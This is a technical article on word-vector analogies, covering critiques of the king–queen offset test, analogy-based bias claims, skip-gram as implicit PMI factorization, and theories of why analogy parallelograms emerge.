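Linzen's last check was to reverse the questions. If adding the offset from *debug* to *debugging* leads from *scream* to *screaming*, subtracting it should lead back. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and states. Linzen attributes that drop to many cities sharing one state, so that different pairs can't all have the same offset. But this doesn't explain why accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, where each country has one capital. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), as one would expect if both depended on how many other words lie close to the right answer.

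Linzen argues that once the exclusion rule is built into the program, a correct answer no longer shows that the vectors are arranged according to the offset picture. This holds even if the rule is common sense, and Linzen agrees that a person would not answer "king" either.

In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives all depend on how similar the words are to each other. They argued against using regular offsets either as a benchmark or as a model of how vectors represent relations. According to Fournier and colleagues, Rogers and colleagues also found that offsets agreed to a similar degree in correct and incorrect analogies. Fournier and colleagues object that this comparison rested on one example, which is too little to establish how much agreement to expect by chance.

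### Forty relations instead of fourteen

Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to cover more kinds of relation than the Google test does. It has 99,200 questions about 40 relations, each with 50 word pairs and equal weight. Ten relations are inflections, such as *student* and *students*, and ten concern word formation, such as *able* and *unable*. Another ten are "lexicographic", including synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes. The last ten are "encyclopedic", including capitals, animal sounds and male–female pairs. If a question has several reasonable answers, the test accepts any of them.

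Gladkova and colleagues used GloVe, another method for fitting word vectors to co-occurrence counts. Their GloVe vectors answered 80.4% of the Google questions correctly but only 28.5% of those in BATS. They also made vectors by compressing a table of PMI values. The best of these, with 1,000 numbers per word, scored 22.1% on BATS. Their accuracy was 77% for capitals, 71% for regular plurals, 33% for opposites such as *up* and *down*, 25% for male–female pairs, 16% for exact synonyms, 2% for animals and their young, and 0% for animals and their shelters (*fox* and *den*). GloVe did well and badly on mostly the same relations.

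The gender result matters because *king* and *queen* are so often the only example people see. It doesn't contradict Levy and Goldberg's 76.5% for family pairs, which came from different vectors, different words and the multiplication formula. But the two figures show how much the apparent strength of a relation can depend on the choice of test. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, also found that vector offsets matched people's judgments of how alike two relations are better for some semantic relations than for others.

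A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing either. Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether the vectors fail to capture a relation or the offset method fails to retrieve it. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (2016), Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka provide evidence that the method can be at fault. They got higher accuracy by averaging over many example pairs. When they also estimated whether each candidate belonged to the right class of words, accuracy rose by up to another 30% for some vectors and relations. To find the capital of France, for example, this means looking for a word that is close to *France* and also resembles other capitals.

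### Doctors, nurses and the exclusion rule

The exclusion rule also affected a public argument about prejudice. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used analogies as evidence that word vectors absorb gender stereotypes from text. Another well-known example is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". Their questionnaire for human raters gave *doctor* and *nurse* as an example of a stereotype, and *king* and *queen* as an appropriate analogy.

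Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual program could not have returned the unbiased answer, *doctor*, because it discards words that appear in the question. When they allowed those words and reran the program on the Google News vectors, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" changed from *gynecologist* to *doctor*. With *he* and *she* in place of *man* and *woman*, it changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. In the analogy about *computer programmer*, the answer changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. Accuracy on the Google test fell from 74% to 21%. In most of the failures, the program returned a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

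Nissim and colleagues describe the new answers as arguably less biased. But the program now returns *doctor* for much the same reason that it returns *king*, because the offset is too small to move the result away from the starting word. Returning *king* doesn't show that the vectors lack information about gender, so returning *doctor* doesn't show that they lack a stereotype. The fairer conclusion is that this type of question can't show whether the vectors contain a stereotype.

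Bolukbasi's team also used a different formula, which takes only *he* and *she* and searches for pairs of nearby words with a similar offset. This reduces the influence of the person asking, and the formula still paired *doctor* with *nurse* when Nissim and colleagues removed the restrictions. However, its results depend on the vocabulary size and on how close together the two words must be. With *man* and *woman*, it gave *midwife* for *doctor* when the vocabulary was the 50,000 most frequent words. When Nissim and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary to 100,000, the answer became *gynecologist*, which is word number 51,839. With 10,000 words, the answer was *doctors*, *nurse* or *woman*, depending on the required closeness.

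Researchers also chose which results to report. In the first version of a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their questions backwards and still found stereotypes to report, according to Nissim and colleagues. When Nissim and colleagues reran the questions from a later version, one of the reported answers appeared, on average, in position 7,172. They object to using analogies to measure bias in word vectors, but say that other methods have found it.

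### Comparing the offsets themselves

Critics had shown that the test was faulty, but not whether its conclusion was false. Fournier and colleagues accused earlier critics of confusing these two questions, and tried to answer the second by measuring the offsets directly.

Fournier and colleagues first separated two reasons why offsets can point the same way. Suppose all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. The offset from *France* to *Paris* will then be roughly parallel to the offset from *China* to *Beijing*, but so will the offsets from *France* to *Beijing* and from *China* to *Paris*. Such vectors distinguish capitals from countries without encoding which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues call the overall agreement between offsets "offset concentration" and calculate it as the average cosine similarity between all the offsets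 in a relation.

For the stricter property, "pairing consistency", they compared the true pairs with shuffled ones. They kept the countries in place, assigned the capitals to the wrong countries and recalculated the offsets, 50 times for each relation. The score is the probability that two true offsets, picked at random, are closer to parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means the true pairs are no more regular than random pairings, and 1 means the true offsets are always closer to parallel. The table gives their results for Google's published word2vec vectors on BATS.

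| Type of relation | Standard test | Question words allowed | Offset concentration | After shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | 16% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Encyclopedic | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Lexicographic | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Inflections and word formation both do better than the standard test suggests. For inflections, the true offsets are usually more parallel than the shuffled ones, even though accuracy falls sharply when the program may return question words. An average cosine similarity of 0.30 is too low to move the result away from the starting word, but it is well above the 0.11 that shuffled pairs produce.

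Encyclopedic relations do much worse. They score higher than word-formation relations on the standard test but lower on pairing consistency, and shuffling hardly reduces their offset concentration. Fournier and colleagues infer that these relations' test scores probably depend a good deal on categories occupying separate regions. Accuracy stays at 20% when the exclusion rule is removed, but this doesn't show that the offsets are strong. In relations such as country and language, two pairs can have the same answer, as when Spanish is the language of both countries. The exclusion rule then makes the right answer impossible, so removing it probably gains about as many correct answers as it loses.

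Scores for lexicographic relations are barely above chance. The encyclopedic average covers ten relations, only one of which is male–female, so it doesn't show how consistent the gender offsets are. But it gives little reason to assume that *king* and *queen* are typical of semantic relations in general.

Fournier and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on next-token prediction, using only the vectors it assigns to tokens before its first layer. Pairing consistency was 0.65 for inflection and 0.73 for word formation, but 0.51 for both encyclopedic and lexicographic relations, which is almost exactly chance. A transformer can compute relations in its later layers, so this is weak evidence about what GPT-2 learned as a whole. But it does not support the idea that next-token training automatically arranges the input vectors into semantic parallelograms.

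Fournier and Dunbar (2021) write in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that related offsets are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but align more than chance would predict. They also warn that a mathematical explanation of success on the standard test may explain the wrong thing, since regular offsets contribute only a little to that success.

### A shared direction without parallel offsets

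In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) examined 19 published sets of word vectors and found even less agreement, with the average cosine similarity between offsets in BATS ranging from 0.05 to 0.11. They then tested whether a flat boundary could separate the starting words of a relation from the answers, such as countries from capitals, which does not require the offsets to be parallel.

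Their program learns this boundary from 49 of the 50 pairs in a relation, choosing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups while tolerating some errors. It then moves a fixed distance from the remaining pair's question word, perpendicular to the boundary, and ranks the words around the point it reaches. It may return any word, including the question word. A separate classifier can improve the ranking by estimating whether each candidate belongs to the right class.

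Kennedy and colleagues removed the classifier to find out how much the direction itself contributes. They scored each method from 0 to 1, combining how many correct answers it found and how highly it ranked them. With the Google News vectors, the nearest neighbours of the starting word scored 0.20, the average of the known offsets scored 0.35 and the new direction scored 0.51. The new direction also beat the average offset in all 19 sets. So the vectors contain directions that help to find related words, even where individual offsets look almost unrelated.

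Kennedy and colleagues' results are good evidence that vectors separate classes of words in a way that a simple method can use. They are less informative about whether the same step connects each word to its particular partner, which is the claim people usually draw from the king and queen equation. The boundary separates capitals from countries, but every country gets the same direction, so the program must rely on closeness to *France* to choose *Paris* over *Beijing*. That could work even if pairing consistency were no better than chance. Kennedy and colleagues also give only one score for BATS as a whole, so readers cannot tell which relations benefit.

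The offset still seems a sensible choice among simple operations. *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words* (Hakami and Bollegala, 2017) compared subtracting two word vectors with adding them, multiplying them entry by entry, and joining them end to end. Subtraction represented relations best on the analogy datasets.

### What the 2013 scores can still support

The 2013 scores remain reasonable evidence that word vectors contain usable information about relations, and for inflections there is now direct evidence of shared directions. The semantic scores are much weaker evidence. They depend mostly on capitals, and separate regions for each category are most easily mistaken for a regular offset in encyclopedic relations of this kind. Skip-gram's 55% in the comparison at 640 dimensions does not measure the share of semantic relations that its vectors encode.

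The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looked. Skip-gram used a window of up to ten words, and Linzen found that with wide windows, a larger part of the score comes from methods that ignore the offset. Some of Skip-gram's 46-point lead over the recurrent network may therefore reflect which words are close together in the vector space. The 2013 tables don't include baselines that ignore the offset, so we can't tell how much.

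The first 2013 paper's result on the SemEval contest is seldom quoted, but it best withstands the objection about excluded words. The paper compared the directions of offsets between given word pairs, so it did not need to search the vocabulary or discard question words. Its vectors came from a network that predicts the next word, which makes the result more relevant to language models than skip-gram's higher scores. But Levy and Goldberg's plain count vectors scored 45.2% on SemEval with the same method, against 44.8% for word2vec. So neither SemEval nor the Google test can establish that training a network to predict words adds anything to what co-occurrence counts contain.

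## What word2vec extracts from co-occurrence counts

In 2014, plain count vectors came close to word2vec on the Google analogy test, which suggested that both methods were using the same information. Levy and Goldberg explained the connection later that year in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. They showed that skip-gram with negative sampling would assign each pair of words its PMI minus a constant if its vectors could have any number of dimensions. Real vectors have far too few dimensions to store this value for every pair, and the result doesn't show which parts of the information they keep. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answered that question for a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

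### The best value for one pair of words

The pointwise mutual information of two words i and j is

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

where P(i) is the share of word i in the text and P(i, j) is the share of the pair among all pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose that P(i) is 0.001, P(j) is 0.002 and P(i, j) is 0.00002. If the words were independent, the pair's share would be 0.001 × 0.002, or 0.000002. The real share is ten times that, so the PMI is ln 10, or 2.30. Independent words have a PMI of zero, and words that tend to avoid each other have a negative one.

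Skip-gram with negative sampling learns to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. In a text with a million neighbouring pairs, the example pair, i with j, occurs 20 times. With k = 5 noise words per real pair, the program also draws five million random pairs, and about 10 of these will also be i with j. The pair is therefore real in about 20 cases out of 30, so the best probability to assign it is 2/3. Since σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), this requires a product x of about 0.69.

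The general derivation follows the same lines. Let N be the number of times the pair really occurs and E the number expected by chance. The part of the objective that depends on this pair's product x = v · u is

N log σ(x) + kE log σ(−x)

Its slope is N σ(−x) − kE σ(x), which is zero when σ(x) / σ(−x) = N / (kE). The left side equals e^x, so

x = log(N / E) − log k = PMI − log k

For the example, this gives 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69, as before. The constant is the same for every pair, and it is zero when there is one noise word per real pair.

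These values can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Skip-gram's word vectors and context vectors form two much narrower tables whose product approximates the large one. This is called matrix factorization. Levy and Goldberg call it implicit because word2vec never builds the large table, but processes one pair at a time and adjusts the vectors.

The table also illustrates the distributional hypothesis. If two words have the same PMI with every neighbour, their rows are identical, and the same word vector can represent both. Harris's "oculist" and "eye-doctor" would therefore have similar vectors even if they never appeared in the same sentence.

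### Why short vectors can't hold the table

The derivation picks the best x for each pair separately, which is only possible if the vectors are long enough for every product to vary independently. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table had almost 36 billion entries. With vectors of 500 numbers, skip-gram has about 190 million adjustable numbers, or one for every 190 entries. If training changes the vector for "dog" to correct its product with "leash", its products with other neighbours change too. Most products must therefore differ from their best values, and the formula doesn't give the size or direction of the errors.

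Some of the targets are impossible to reach, because two words that never occur together have a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity. This has little effect on word2vec, since a product of −5 already implies a probability of less than 1% that the pair is real, and lowering it further barely reduces the loss. But a method that minimises squared errors can't work with infinite entries, so researchers often use positive PMI, or PPMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg offer the intuition that people easily think of words that go together, such as "Canada" and "snow", but find it much harder to think of words that occur together less often than chance would predict, such as "Canada" and "desert".

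How a method distributes its errors matters more than their total. With k = 1, the full PPMI table came within 0.00009% of the objective's optimum, while skip-gram with vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7.4%. Yet skip-gram scored higher on the grammar-only analogies from the first 2013 paper, with 59.0% against the table's 44.5%. On the Google test, the table scored higher, with 65.5% against skip-gram's 54.0%.

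Levy and Goldberg also compressed the PPMI table with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the short vectors that reproduce a table with the smallest total squared error. With 1,000 numbers per word, the vectors scored 44.8% on the grammar-only questions. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram did better because its loss gives more weight to frequent pairs, whereas SVD weights all entries equally. Finding the best compression under arbitrary weights is computationally hard, and there is no general formula for the answer.

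*Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) later expressed skip-gram's loss as an explicit factorization of the same PMI table without assuming long vectors. This confirmed that the PMI table is skip-gram's target, but it still didn't give the short vectors themselves.

### A loss that can be solved

*The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (Jaffe, Kluger and colleagues, 2020) simplified the original skip-gram loss by keeping only the terms that matter when the vectors are small, then solved the simplified problem exactly. The solution comes almost directly from a table of co-occurrence probabilities. The paper's one test on text used 1,000 frequent words from *Alice in Wonderland*, each represented by a single number, and the correlation between the simple solution and the real word2vec solution was 0.77. The match was closer for pictures of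 handwritten digits, with a correlation above 0.999.

Karkada and colleagues simplified the negative-sampling loss in a similar way and tested it at a much larger scale. For a real pair with product x, word2vec's penalty is log(1 + e^−x). Near x = 0, this is approximately log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. At x = 1, the exact penalty is 0.313 and the approximation gives 0.318. At x = 3, the exact penalty is 0.049 but the approximation still gives 0.318, so it is accurate only for fairly small products.

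With this change, and with equal weight on real and random pairs, the best product for a single pair is

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The numerator is how often the pair occurs minus how often it would occur by chance, and the denominator is the average of those two frequencies. For the example pair, the fraction is 0.000018 / 0.000011, or 1.64.

M* and PMI both depend only on the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence, and they nearly agree when that ratio is close to 1. At a ratio of 2, PMI is 0.69 and M* is 0.67. They differ more when the ratio is very large or very small, because PMI is unbounded and M* stays between −2 and 2. Words that never occur together get an M* of −2 instead of a PMI of minus infinity.

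This helps correct PMI's well-known tendency to exaggerate rare events. Suppose a word occurs only once in a text, next to a word with a share of 0.001. That single occurrence gives a ratio of 1,000 and a PMI of 6.91, three times that of the pair in the example. M* gives the rare pair 2.00 and the example pair 1.64. A method that compresses PMI by minimising squared errors uses much of its limited capacity on such extreme entries. Using M* leaves more of that capacity for the rest of the table.

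### The strongest patterns in the table

Karkada and colleagues then proved that, under a particular weighting of the pairs, their loss equals, apart from constants, the sum of the squared differences between the products of the short vectors and the entries of M*. By a classical theorem about matrices, the best solution for any vector length d consists of the top d eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

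An eigenvector of such a table gives every word a score. Its contribution to the entry for a pair of words is the product of their two scores and the eigenvalue. Adding the contributions of all the eigenvectors reproduces the table exactly, and those with the largest eigenvalues account for most of it. The following invented table has two winter words and two summer words.

| | scarf | sledge | swimsuit | sandcastle |
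|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarf | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| sledge | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| swimsuit | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| sandcastle | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If each word gets only one number, the best values are about 0.75 for *scarf* and *sledge* and −0.96 for *swimsuit* and *sandcastle*. The sign separates winter from summer, although the table has no entry for the season. Multiplying the numbers for two words gives 0.56 for the winter pair, 0.91 for the summer pair and −0.71 for mixed pairs.

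The compression raises the value for *scarf* and *sledge* from 0.2 to 0.56 because the same summer words rarely appear with either word. If the original value was low because few texts in the sample happened to mention both, 0.56 may be a better estimate than the count. But if people who write about sledges really do tend to leave out scarves, the compression has lost that fact. The mathematics does not distinguish these two cases.

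### Learning one pattern at a time

Karkada and colleagues also worked out the order in which training finds the patterns. The vectors start out tiny and random. Each pattern then grows along an S-shaped curve, staying almost invisible for a while before rising quickly and levelling off at its eigenvalue. The time this takes is approximately

τ = (1/λ) × ln(λ / s)

where λ is the eigenvalue and s is the pattern's squared strength at the start. Patterns with larger eigenvalues come first.

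In the four-word example, the eigenvalues are 2.94, 1.00, 0.46 and 0.40. If every pattern starts with a squared strength of one millionth, the split between winter and summer appears at about time 5.1 and the second pattern at about 13.8. The second pattern separates *scarf* from *sledge* and does not involve the summer words. After the model learns it, the product of the *scarf* and *sledge* vectors falls from 0.56 to 0.06, which is closer to the true entry of 0.2. The model learns the general rule first and the exception later, provided its vectors have enough dimensions for both. Stopping training early has much the same effect as using shorter vectors.

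The proof is complete only for vectors that line up with the eigenvectors when training begins. For small random vectors, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that drops some terms. They argue that these terms stay small but leave a rigorous bound to future work. Their experiments support the derivation. When they trained the simplified model on Wikipedia text, its patterns grew at close to the predicted times, even though they used ordinary random batches of text and starting vectors that were not especially small.

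### What the vectors learned from Wikipedia

For the main comparison, Karkada and colleagues used English Wikipedia from November 2023. They discarded articles with fewer than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles and 2 billion words. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary and gave each a vector of 200 numbers. Each word's context consisted of 32 neighbours.

To interpret the patterns, they listed the words whose vectors lay closest to each main direction. For the first direction, in both word2vec and the simplified model, these were names such as "jones", "scott" and "michael". For the second they included "government", "council" and "established" or "establishment", and for the third "adjacent", "located" and "bay". The researchers read these directions as biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. War was the tenth direction in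 the simplified model and the eleventh in word2vec. By the hundredth direction the lists no longer made sense, and the simplified model's included "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon".

Such labels are easy to read into a list of words after the fact, and Karkada and colleagues did not ask independent raters to check them. The directions also depend on the training text. The biography direction presumably comes first because Wikipedia has many articles about people, and a collection of recipes would give a different order.

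They then compared five sets of vectors. The first two come from training, and the other three from building a table of counts and factorizing it directly. MEN and WordSim353 test word similarity and are scored by the correlation between the model's ranking of word pairs and people's.

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
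| M*, factorized directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PPMI, factorized directly | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorized directly | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Factorizing M* gives almost the same analogy score as word2vec, without training on individual word pairs. The calculation took about ten minutes on a home graphics card. PPMI is nearly as good as the others on word similarity and falls behind only on analogies. Unmodified PMI does poorly even though M* uses the same ratios, which shows how much the extreme entries lower its score.

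The usual objections to the analogy test apply here, since the program excluded the question words and used a wide context. Only 53% of the questions remained after the researchers restricted the vocabulary. The scores are better evidence that word2vec's vectors resemble the simplified model's than that either set encodes relations as directions. Comparing the directions independently supports the resemblance, because word2vec's line up closely with the simplified model's and less well with PPMI's.

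### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a modified word2vec. Among other changes, Karkada and colleagues gave each word one vector instead of skip-gram's two. With only one vector per word, the model can't reproduce patterns with negative eigenvalues, but 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues in the Wikipedia table were zero or positive, far more than 200-number vectors can represent.

The special weighting is the more restrictive condition. It reduces the influence of frequent words and pairs so that every entry in M* counts equally, which makes an exact solution possible. Ordinary word2vec discards many occurrences of common words, which has a similar effect but doesn't meet the condition exactly. When the researchers changed one thing at a time, the approximate loss hardly altered how the patterns grew, while the weighting separated them into clean steps. In ordinary word2vec, the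 patterns mix slightly as they develop.

The theory also assumes very small starting vectors and training in infinitely small steps on the complete statistics of the text. The experiments relaxed both assumptions with little loss of accuracy, but they did not include GloVe or training at the largest scales. Their version of word2vec used one noise word per real pair. Levy and Goldberg's earlier results improved with more noise words, so word2vec could probably score higher than 68.0%.

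For ordinary word2vec, the eigenvector account is an approximation with good experimental support. The dependence on counts holds regardless of that account, because the negative-sampling loss depends on the text only through the frequencies of words and of neighbouring pairs, however many dimensions the vectors have.

### Counting and predicting

Researchers were compressing tables of counts long before word2vec. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a large body of text, then uses SVD to reduce the table of counts to a few hundred dimensions. Plato's problem is how people come to know so much from so little information. Children, for example, learn more words than anyone teaches them.

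Landauer and Dumais argued that people can infer much of their vocabulary knowledge indirectly. A passage about sledges affects what a reader can infer about toboggans and other winter words, even if it doesn't mention them, because these words share many of the same contexts. Landauer and Dumais reported that their program learned English vocabulary from text at a rate comparable to schoolchildren, with no prior information about which words or objects are similar. They stressed the importance of choosing the right number of dimensions, such as 300. The result shows how much a program can learn from co-occurrence counts once it compresses them, but it doesn't show that children learn in the same way.

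After 2013, many researchers came to believe that models that predict words are better than methods that count them. A systematic comparison by Marco Baroni and colleagues in 2014 seemed to confirm this. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), suspected that the comparison had been unfair. Word2vec came with useful settings that its designers had already tuned, while the counting methods used defaults.

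One such setting is the distribution of noise words, which word2vec draws in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75. This makes rare words more likely to appear as noise than their frequency alone would. The same change works in the PMI formula, where it raises the assumed probability of rare neighbours and so lowers their PMI, partly correcting the exaggeration described above. By itself, it improved the results of the PPMI-based methods by more than 3 points per task on average.

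Levy and colleagues applied such settings to every method that could use them. They built 672 sets of vectors from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, chose the settings on one half of each test, and measured the results on the other half. The scores below are for two words of context on each side, and the analogy columns use the multiplication formula.

| Method | MEN similarity | Google analogies | Grammar-only analogies |
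|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPMI table | 0.744 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| PPMI compressed with SVD | 0.777 | 59.1% | 46.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.773 | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| GloVe | 0.728 | 66.6% | 59.1% |

No method is best on every task. SVD and skip-gram score about the same on similarity, and the full table of counts comes close to skip-gram on the Google test, trailing by only 3.7 points when each method's best result across all window sizes is used. The choice of settings often made more difference than the choice of method.

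Skip-gram keeps a clear lead on the grammar-only questions. This qualifies Levy and Goldberg's earlier finding that count vectors nearly matched it on the same set. Unlike skip-gram's vectors, those count vectors recorded each neighbour's position, and word order is useful for grammar. To explain the remaining gap, Levy and colleagues suggest that skip-gram may make better use of common words such as "the" and "many", or that it may benefit from the negative associations that PPMI sets to zero.

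M* keeps those negative associations, and Karkada and colleagues came within two points of word2vec on the Google test by factorizing it. This suggests that compressed PPMI did poorly on analogies because of the choice of table, not because it relied on counts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Karkada and colleagues don't report the grammatical questions separately and their PPMI formula lacks the smoothing that Levy and colleagues found very useful. In the 2015 study, switching to word2vec's recommended settings raised SVD from 45.2% to 54.7% on the Google test with the ordinary offset formula, so better settings might close part of the 16-point gap between PPMI and M*.

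Predicting still has a practical advantage over counting because word2vec can read through a text without storing a huge table. When Levy and colleagues moved to a collection of 10.5 billion words, the counting methods needed too much memory to run efficiently, while skip-gram took about half a day for each choice of settings. Skip-gram's score on the Google test rose to 75.8%.

These results don't cover every model from 2013. Levy and colleagues note that CBOW is hard to express as a factorization of a table of word pairs, because it combines the words in each window. The recurrent network behind the original king and queen equation fits that description even less, because it processes words in order.

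### What compression keeps

Skip-gram has the same loss on two texts with the same words and the same counts of neighbouring pairs, even if the texts make opposite claims. The resulting vectors differ only through chance, such as the random starting values, and otherwise contain only information from pairwise co-occurrence statistics.

The co-occurrence table for Karkada and colleagues' 10,000 words has about 50 million distinct entries, but their vectors hold only 2 million numbers, so the vectors can't simply list which words go together. The model must describe many entries with the same pattern, and it drops whatever is specific to a few pairs. A text's season could similarly summarize millions of separate facts about winter words. The directions for government and geography are reasonable candidates for latent variables of this kind.

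An eigenvector need not correspond to a single real variable. Eigenvectors are ranked by how much of the table they account for, and each is at right angles to all the others. Real variables can overlap, as when a text about a war between two governments belongs to several topics at once, and a distinction that matters a great deal to people may affect only a few words. Gender and tense, for instance, don't appear as single eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues found that the offsets in the analogy test are mostly spread over a handful of the leading eigenvectors, mixed with noise from many others.

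## Why word analogies form parallelograms

The eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table show which patterns short vectors keep, but not why the offset from *man* to *woman* should resemble the offset from *king* to *queen*. If the two offsets are equal, the four words form the corners of a parallelogram, and *king* minus *man* plus *woman* equals *queen*. Word2vec isn't trained on analogies, so the explanation has to come from how people use these words in text.

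### Ratios of context words

Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2014, when they designed the word-vector method GloVe. As Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) recount in *RAND-WALK*, they proposed that *queen* solves the analogy because, for a context word χ,

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

where p(χ | king) is the probability of finding χ near *king*. Suppose that "he" makes up 2% of the words near *king* and 0.5% of those near *queen*, and 4% of the words near *man* and 1% of those near *woman*. Both ratios are 4, although "he" is twice as common near *man* as near *king*. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives "sleep" and "food" as examples of words for which both ratios are about 1. The ratios differ from 1 for words such as "she", "dress" and "Henry".

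The logarithm of such a ratio is a difference between two PMI values, because the overall frequency of χ cancels out. Lee uses this to show that, with full vectors of PMI values, the squared distance between *king* minus *man* plus *woman* and a candidate answer is the sum, over all context words, of the squared difference between the two log ratios. The offset method therefore picks the word whose ratios match best.

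For word2vec's learned vectors, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove a similar result on the assumption that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly. The product of the vector for *king* and the context vector for χ is then PMI(king, χ) − log k. Subtracting the same expression for *queen* gives

u_χ · (v_king − v_queen) = log [ p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ]

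and the same holds for *man* and *woman*. If the ratios match for every χ, the difference between the two offsets has a product of zero with every context vector. As long as the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the offsets must be equal. The proof also works in reverse, from equal offsets to equal ratios.

A perfect parallelogram is therefore the same fact as a perfect match of ratios, expressed in geometry.

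Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that, under some further assumptions, the distance between two word vectors depends only on log [p(x | y) × p(y | x)], which measures how strongly each word predicts the other. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, so they predict that this quantity should be about equal for all the word pairs in a relation. Across the 14 categories of the Google analogy test, accuracy was lower where the quantity varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Its variance was 0.35 for common capitals, where accuracy was 95.4%, and 4.01 for currencies, where accuracy was 9.2%.

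The correlation could instead arise because some word pairs are rare. The median country-currency pair occurs together only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for a country and its capital in the common-capitals category. Rare pairs have noisy counts and poorly fitted vectors, and either problem could both lower accuracy and raise the variance.

### A theory of topics

The ratio proof doesn't explain why the ratios match, and it assumes an exact fit that short vectors can't achieve. When Arora and colleagues fitted short vectors to PMI values, the average error was 17%. They point out that errors of this size could easily exceed the gap between the best answer to an analogy and the runner-up.

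They used a latent-variable model of how people write. In this model, the topic of a text at each moment is a vector c that changes slowly as the text goes on. The probability of writing a word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), so a word is likely when its vector points in the same direction as c. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately the dot product of their vectors divided by the number of dimensions. This explains why vectors with few dimensions match PMI, which Levy and Goldberg's derivation does not explain.

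The even spread also reduces noise. Each context word gives one slightly wrong equation for the offset between *king* and *queen*. With tens of thousands of equations and only a few hundred unknowns, most of the errors cancel. According to the theorem, the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(n/d) for n words and d dimensions. That factor is about 15 for the 68,430 words in the paper's experiments and 300-dimensional vectors. However, the theorem assumes the ratio condition and allows only for noise in it.

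Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales (2019) start from paraphrases instead. In their account, a word paraphrases a group of words if it predicts the same neighbours as the group. They derive analogies from these paraphrases and include explicit error terms. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that the result holds in practice.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object to the assumption of an even spread. In Wikipedia text, the meaningful eigenvalues of the PMI table vary widely, whereas they would all be equal if the space of meanings were perfectly spherical. The leading eigenvectors also have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogies, which would be surprising in a space with no preferred directions.

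Arora and colleagues' own measurements support the objection. The smallest spread of their vectors in any direction was 11, compared with a typical value (the quadratic mean) of 34.3. Eigenvalues are the squares of these numbers, so the average eigenvalue is almost ten times the smallest, and the distribution is far from spherical. The noise reduction can still work, because it only requires that the smallest value isn't tiny compared with the typical one. But a space that is alike in every direction can't explain why one particular direction should correspond to gender.

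### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues build the directions into their model. They took the idea from psychology experiments in which researchers describe words by lists of features. In the model, each word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal, feminine or masculine, and adjective or noun. Each attribute is +1 or −1, and every combination of values is a word, so there are 2^d words.

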